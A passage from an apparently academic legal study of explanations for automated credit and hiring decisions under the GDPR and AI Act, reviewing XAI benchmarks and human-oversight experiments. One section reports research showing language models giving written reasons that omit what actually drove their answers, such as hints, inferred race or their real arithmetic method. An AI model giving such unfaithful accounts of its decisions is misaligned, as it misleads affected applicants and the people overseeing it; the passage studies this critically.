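Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), including Langenbucher, support the idea of a neutral intermediary by treating explanations as a public good. In economics, a public good benefits people who have not paid for it, so companies tend to supply too little of it. The idea fits lending reasonably well, because a lender bears the whole cost of a revealing explanation while much of the benefit goes to other borrowers, who learn about a doubtful rule. An intermediary would also have to choose between explanation methods, but it would have no stake in the answer.

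Better benchmarks would make it easier to choose an explanation method. Researchers can write the rule behind an artificial dataset, so they know which inputs matter and can check whether a method finds them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) presents a new attribution method and compares it with others on artificial data and on two public datasets about income and credit. No method was best in all conditions, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking, including the one that puts SHAP first under every provision. The paper warns that a company that picks a method by reputation risks giving people plausible but inaccurate explanations, and it recommends telling users how faithful each method was in tests.

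A good benchmark result is weak evidence that the explanation in a particular bank letter is correct, because the bank's real model may not resemble the artificial models in the benchmark. It also doesn't ensure that the explanation helps the reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even with fully correct explanations, only some of their 200 participants could predict a classifier's output well above chance.

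### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can write an explanation of its own output, which is usually much easier to read than a SHAP chart. Suppose the retailer's recruitment tool runs on such a model. It gives an applicant 58 points and adds that she has strong qualifications but has never managed a team. No human reads her CV, and when she asks for an explanation, the retailer sends her what the model wrote.

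The model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so they need not match whatever produced the 58 points. Reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it. If the model writes them first, they may have influenced the score, but something else in the CV could have shaped both the reasons and the score.

Researchers have measured the mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the causes of its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave two models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, sample questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

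Two years later, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason in writing before they answer. They slipped hints into the questions. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages should not be applied to a tool that a retailer buys today. But the test shows that detailed written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

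In 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested a situation closer to the retailer's by having several language models assess job applicants. When the instructions included realistic details, such as the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top tenth, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black over white candidates. They could infer race from clues such as a college affiliation, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this, and a rejected candidate who read it would have found only ordinary professional grounds.

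Karvonen and Marks also used an interpretability tool, a technique for examining a model's internal activity, to find and neutralise patterns that correlated with race and gender. This reduced the difference to less than 2.5 per cent in every test, which is good evidence that the patterns affected the decisions.

Anthropic's researchers used another such tool in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. The researchers reported that the tool gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

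These tools need access to the model's internals, which a retailer or its supplier lacks if it uses a commercial model over the internet. The model maker has access but does not owe the applicant an explanation, and the minimum information it must give companies that build on its model does not include an analysis of individual outputs.

The retailer can still test the stated reason from outside. It could resubmit the applicant's CV with a year of managing a team added, then with a 14-month gap removed. Because a language model may score the same CV differently each time, the retailer should run each version perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. If adding the team experience leaves the average at 58 and removing the gap raises it to 72, the reason the retailer gave her was not the main reason for her score.

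In that case the sentence should not satisfy the GDPR as the CJEU interpreted it in Dun & Bradstreet. The sentence is concise and intelligible, as the court required, but the explanation must also cover the procedure and principles "actually applied". The sentence is an output of that procedure and does not explain it, so the retailer could not meet this requirement by arguing that it disclosed exactly what its system produced. In a better answer, the retailer would tell the applicant that a language model scored her CV, what instructions the model had, which data it used and which changes to her CV altered the score in tests.

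No court appears to have decided this point, and a case may be slow to arise. The applicant has never managed a team, so she has no obvious reason to doubt the explanation she read. The judgment gives her no general right to check it, and unless the retailer has run the test, it may not know the explanation is untrue either.

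## Studies of people who read explanations

A true explanation can still be unusable to a loan applicant. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in law and AI to judge technical explanations of a refused loan against the GDPR. They approached about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Even these specialists generally found the explanations hard to understand.

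### How legal experts judged the explanations

Each expert played the in-house adviser of a bank that has to explain refusals to ordinary customers. The bank's model had learned from 1,000 German loans of the 1970s, which the researchers updated by, for example, replacing telephone ownership with ownership of an electric car. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour and two of these three local explanations:

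- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- a table of counterfactuals produced by DiCE
- two if-then rules from a method called LORE, one for the refusal and one for the opposite result

The experts assessed the explanations for two refused customers, one who was a bad risk and one who had been wrongly classed as one. After each explanation, State and colleagues asked how well the expert understood the decision and what was missing or misleading. They also asked whether a customer could use the explanation to contest the decision and to check that it was lawful and fair.

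Some of the material was confusing. According to one counterfactual, a customer with no current account would have got the loan with an overdrawn account and a guarantor. The table gave no reason why an overdrawn account is better than none, and a customer might take this as advice to open an account and overdraw it. One LORE rule began with the condition "checking_account <= 0.16", which is meaningless to anyone who does not know how the model encodes accounts.

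The experts were most critical of the general SHAP chart, because it did not deal with the customer's own case. One found the individual SHAP chart "too difficult for me". A small majority thought a customer could use the counterfactuals to contest a refusal, but the group thought they were inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that such an explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help her assess the risk of discrimination.

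The experts disagreed about much else. One called LORE's rules "hardly helpful", and another called them "fairly intelligible". They were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the decision. One pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is true, but such a customer can say little more than that she disagrees. In two of the interviews, experts wanted the bank to add a justification, much as Górski does. An opposing comment was that the usual purpose of an explanation is to understand causes, not to establish lawfulness.

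The experts gave nearly the same answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. They were rating explanations rather than looking for errors, so this does not show that they would have missed the mistake.

The study was small and included no bank customers, and most of the experts were academics from the researchers' own network. State and colleagues concede that some questions were leading, and they had the experts assume that the bank was honest. But the experts' main objection is serious, because if a data protection lawyer cannot follow a chart, a bank will struggle to argue that it is "intelligible" to a customer, as the GDPR requires.

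### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A customer who is happy with an explanation may not have understood it, and one who has understood it may still be unable to get a wrong decision changed. Tests of explanations can measure four different outcomes, and EU rules do not all call for the same ones:

| Outcome | How to test it | Where EU rules call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask readers whether they are satisfied | Not enough under any of the laws below, though ALTAI's survey of users measures little else |
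| Understanding | Ask readers what the result would be if the facts were different | GDPR (Article 15), Consumer Credit Directive, Platform Work Directive, AI Act (Articles 13 and 86) |
| Relying correctly | Mix wrong outputs with right ones and count which ones readers follow | AI Act (Articles 13 and 14) |
| Contesting successfully | Plant errors in decisions and count how many readers get corrected | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive and Platform Work Directive, through rights to contest a decision or have it reviewed |

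A loan applicant who misreads "income: −20" may feel informed without understanding the refusal. The last row leaves out Article 86 of the AI Act because that article does not itself include a right to contest. None of these laws guarantees that a challenge will succeed, but a right to contest would be of little use if people with good grounds regularly lost.

### Whether overseers correct a discriminatory system

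Article 14 of the AI Act depends on overseers who notice when a system is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited more than 500 "applicants", who did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. Their "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and Germans.

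Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. About a third worked alone, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Those with a model saw a grade for each characteristic, calculated with LIME. Under the generic model, for example, they might see two pluses beside "Male" and two minuses beside "Female". The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

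Even when the model strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender gap, but German participants still favoured German applicants. With the generic model, Italian applicants were at a disadvantage and the preference for women disappeared. The conference paper reports that this preference turned into discrimination against women. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds this reversal among male participants.

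The professionals therefore ignored much of the generic model's useful advice but still picked up some of its bias. Lenders who used it got back an average of 110 points on a loan of 100. They would have got 120 by always following it, and 115 with the fair model. The more discriminatory advice was also more profitable for these lenders, which makes it harder to tell a good override from a bad one.

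Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants rated the fair and the discriminatory models as equally fair, accurate and easy to understand. This is a good reason not to judge oversight by overseers' own assessments. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A bank could help more by telling its staff to disregard any grade for nationality than by improving its charts, which would not solve the problem.

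The experiment does not show whether the LIME grades helped, because everyone who had a model also saw the grades. Only a few euros were at stake, and adding up numbers is a poor proxy for real work. The results support the conclusion of the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An American experiment found much stronger reliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men applying for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reports that participants' choices matched the bias of moderately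 biased AI and were only slightly less biased than the advice of severely biased AI. People selected the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), which appears to be describing the same experiment.

How the candidates compared probably explains part of the difference. In the European experiment, the candidates differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had their own reasons to prefer one. When two candidates are equally good, the AI's recommendation may be the only reason to choose one over the other.

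The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means parity:

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
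| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched themselves | 0.85 |

Recruiters in the last group did better with candidates they found themselves (0.88) than with those they took from the AI's list (0.79), so part of the benefit came from being able to look beyond that list. The recruiter in the earlier example reads only the 40 highest-ranked CVs, so she cannot select a woman ranked 41st, however carefully she reads.

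The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so this was not a randomised experiment. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The portal hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which many employers do not do. Kaya and Bogers did not test explanations, so their results support human involvement but do not show that a chart would improve it.

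The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' data protection authority, considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A retailer can check this only by comparing final decisions with the software's recommendations. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of this kind and warns that without it, oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

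### What explanations do for understanding and trust

In several controlled experiments, the effect of explanations depended on what was measured. In 2022, Warren, Keane and Byrne tested 127 volunteers on the decisions of a simple AI system. People who read counterfactual explanations predicted the decisions better than people who received no explanation, but no better than people who read plain causal statements. They also found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal statements and trusted them more. A bank that chose its explanation letters by customer satisfaction would therefore prefer counterfactuals, although these volunteers understood causal statements just as well.

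People who understand a model do not always rely on it correctly either. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who saw a simple formula with few factors were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. This counts against Rudin's case for interpretable models, at least where a busy employee has to catch errors one at a time. An expert with time to study the formula is in a better position to find them.

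In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested a situation close to the pneumonia example. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians sometimes received AI advice, and sometimes also an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced that advice. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models.

| Help the clinicians received | Correct diagnoses |
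|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.5% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 64.0% |

Clinicians did best when they received good advice with an explanation. When the advice was bad, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.7 to 64.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result for bad advice matters more for Article 14, because human overseers are needed mainly when the system is wrong. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

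Explanations can reduce this overreliance if they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five experiments in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. In the loan example, this result favours the letter of reasons over the letter of attributions, because the applicant can check the amounts in it herself. But a maze is far simpler than a credit file, and she can check only the facts, not whether the bank weighed them properly.

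### Whether readers can contest a decision

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that an applicant who understands a refusal may still lack the evidence to challenge it. Access to the algorithm may not be enough either. The paper mentions six cases against platforms in which the algorithm came under full scrutiny, and all six failed on points of legal doctrine.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability modestly, as information a person can use "as a basis" for demanding that a decision be revoked. Whether the demand succeeds also depends on the law and other conditions. It would be unfair to fault a well-written letter explaining the decision if the demand failed because the reviewer had no authority to change the result, as may happen under the Consumer Credit Directive.

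In 2023, Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. The explanation improved participants' view of the information they received, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer to them. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured perceived fairness, and no participant had a real refusal to overturn.

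A bank could test more directly whether its letters help people recognise a wrong refusal. It could send trial letters to 400 volunteers, plant an error in half of the decisions, and let everyone ask for a review. If 60 of the 200 people with an error asked for one, and so did 60 of the other 200, the letters would not have helped them tell a wrong refusal from a right one. If the numbers were 120 and 20, the letters would be helping. The bank would then have to count how many of those 120 errors its reviewers corrected, because reviewers could still miss errors that readers had caught.

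### Whether a right is worth having if few people use it

Most people who are refused a loan or a job will probably never ask for an explanation. The right to one arguably still benefits everyone, because a company that may have to explain any decision must keep records, check its reasons and drop rules it would be embarrassed to defend.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The company fined in Hamburg rewrote its refusals, but Uber kept withholding information after it lost in court.

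Low use of the right matters less for decisions made by software than for those made by people, because a faulty rule affects many people in the same way. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 1 per cent of them ask why, and the same fault causes one refusal in twenty. About five of the 100 letters will concern that fault, and a single successful complaint could expose a problem that affects 500 people. But if each reader has only a one in ten chance of spotting the fault, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five will miss it. The right can therefore still expose faults when few people use it, provided that they can understand the explanations.

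The right may also give companies a reason to write letters that sound helpful, even if they are not. A bank, for example, may notice that satisfied customers do not complain. Outside audits of the letters would counter this, because they do not depend on complaints.
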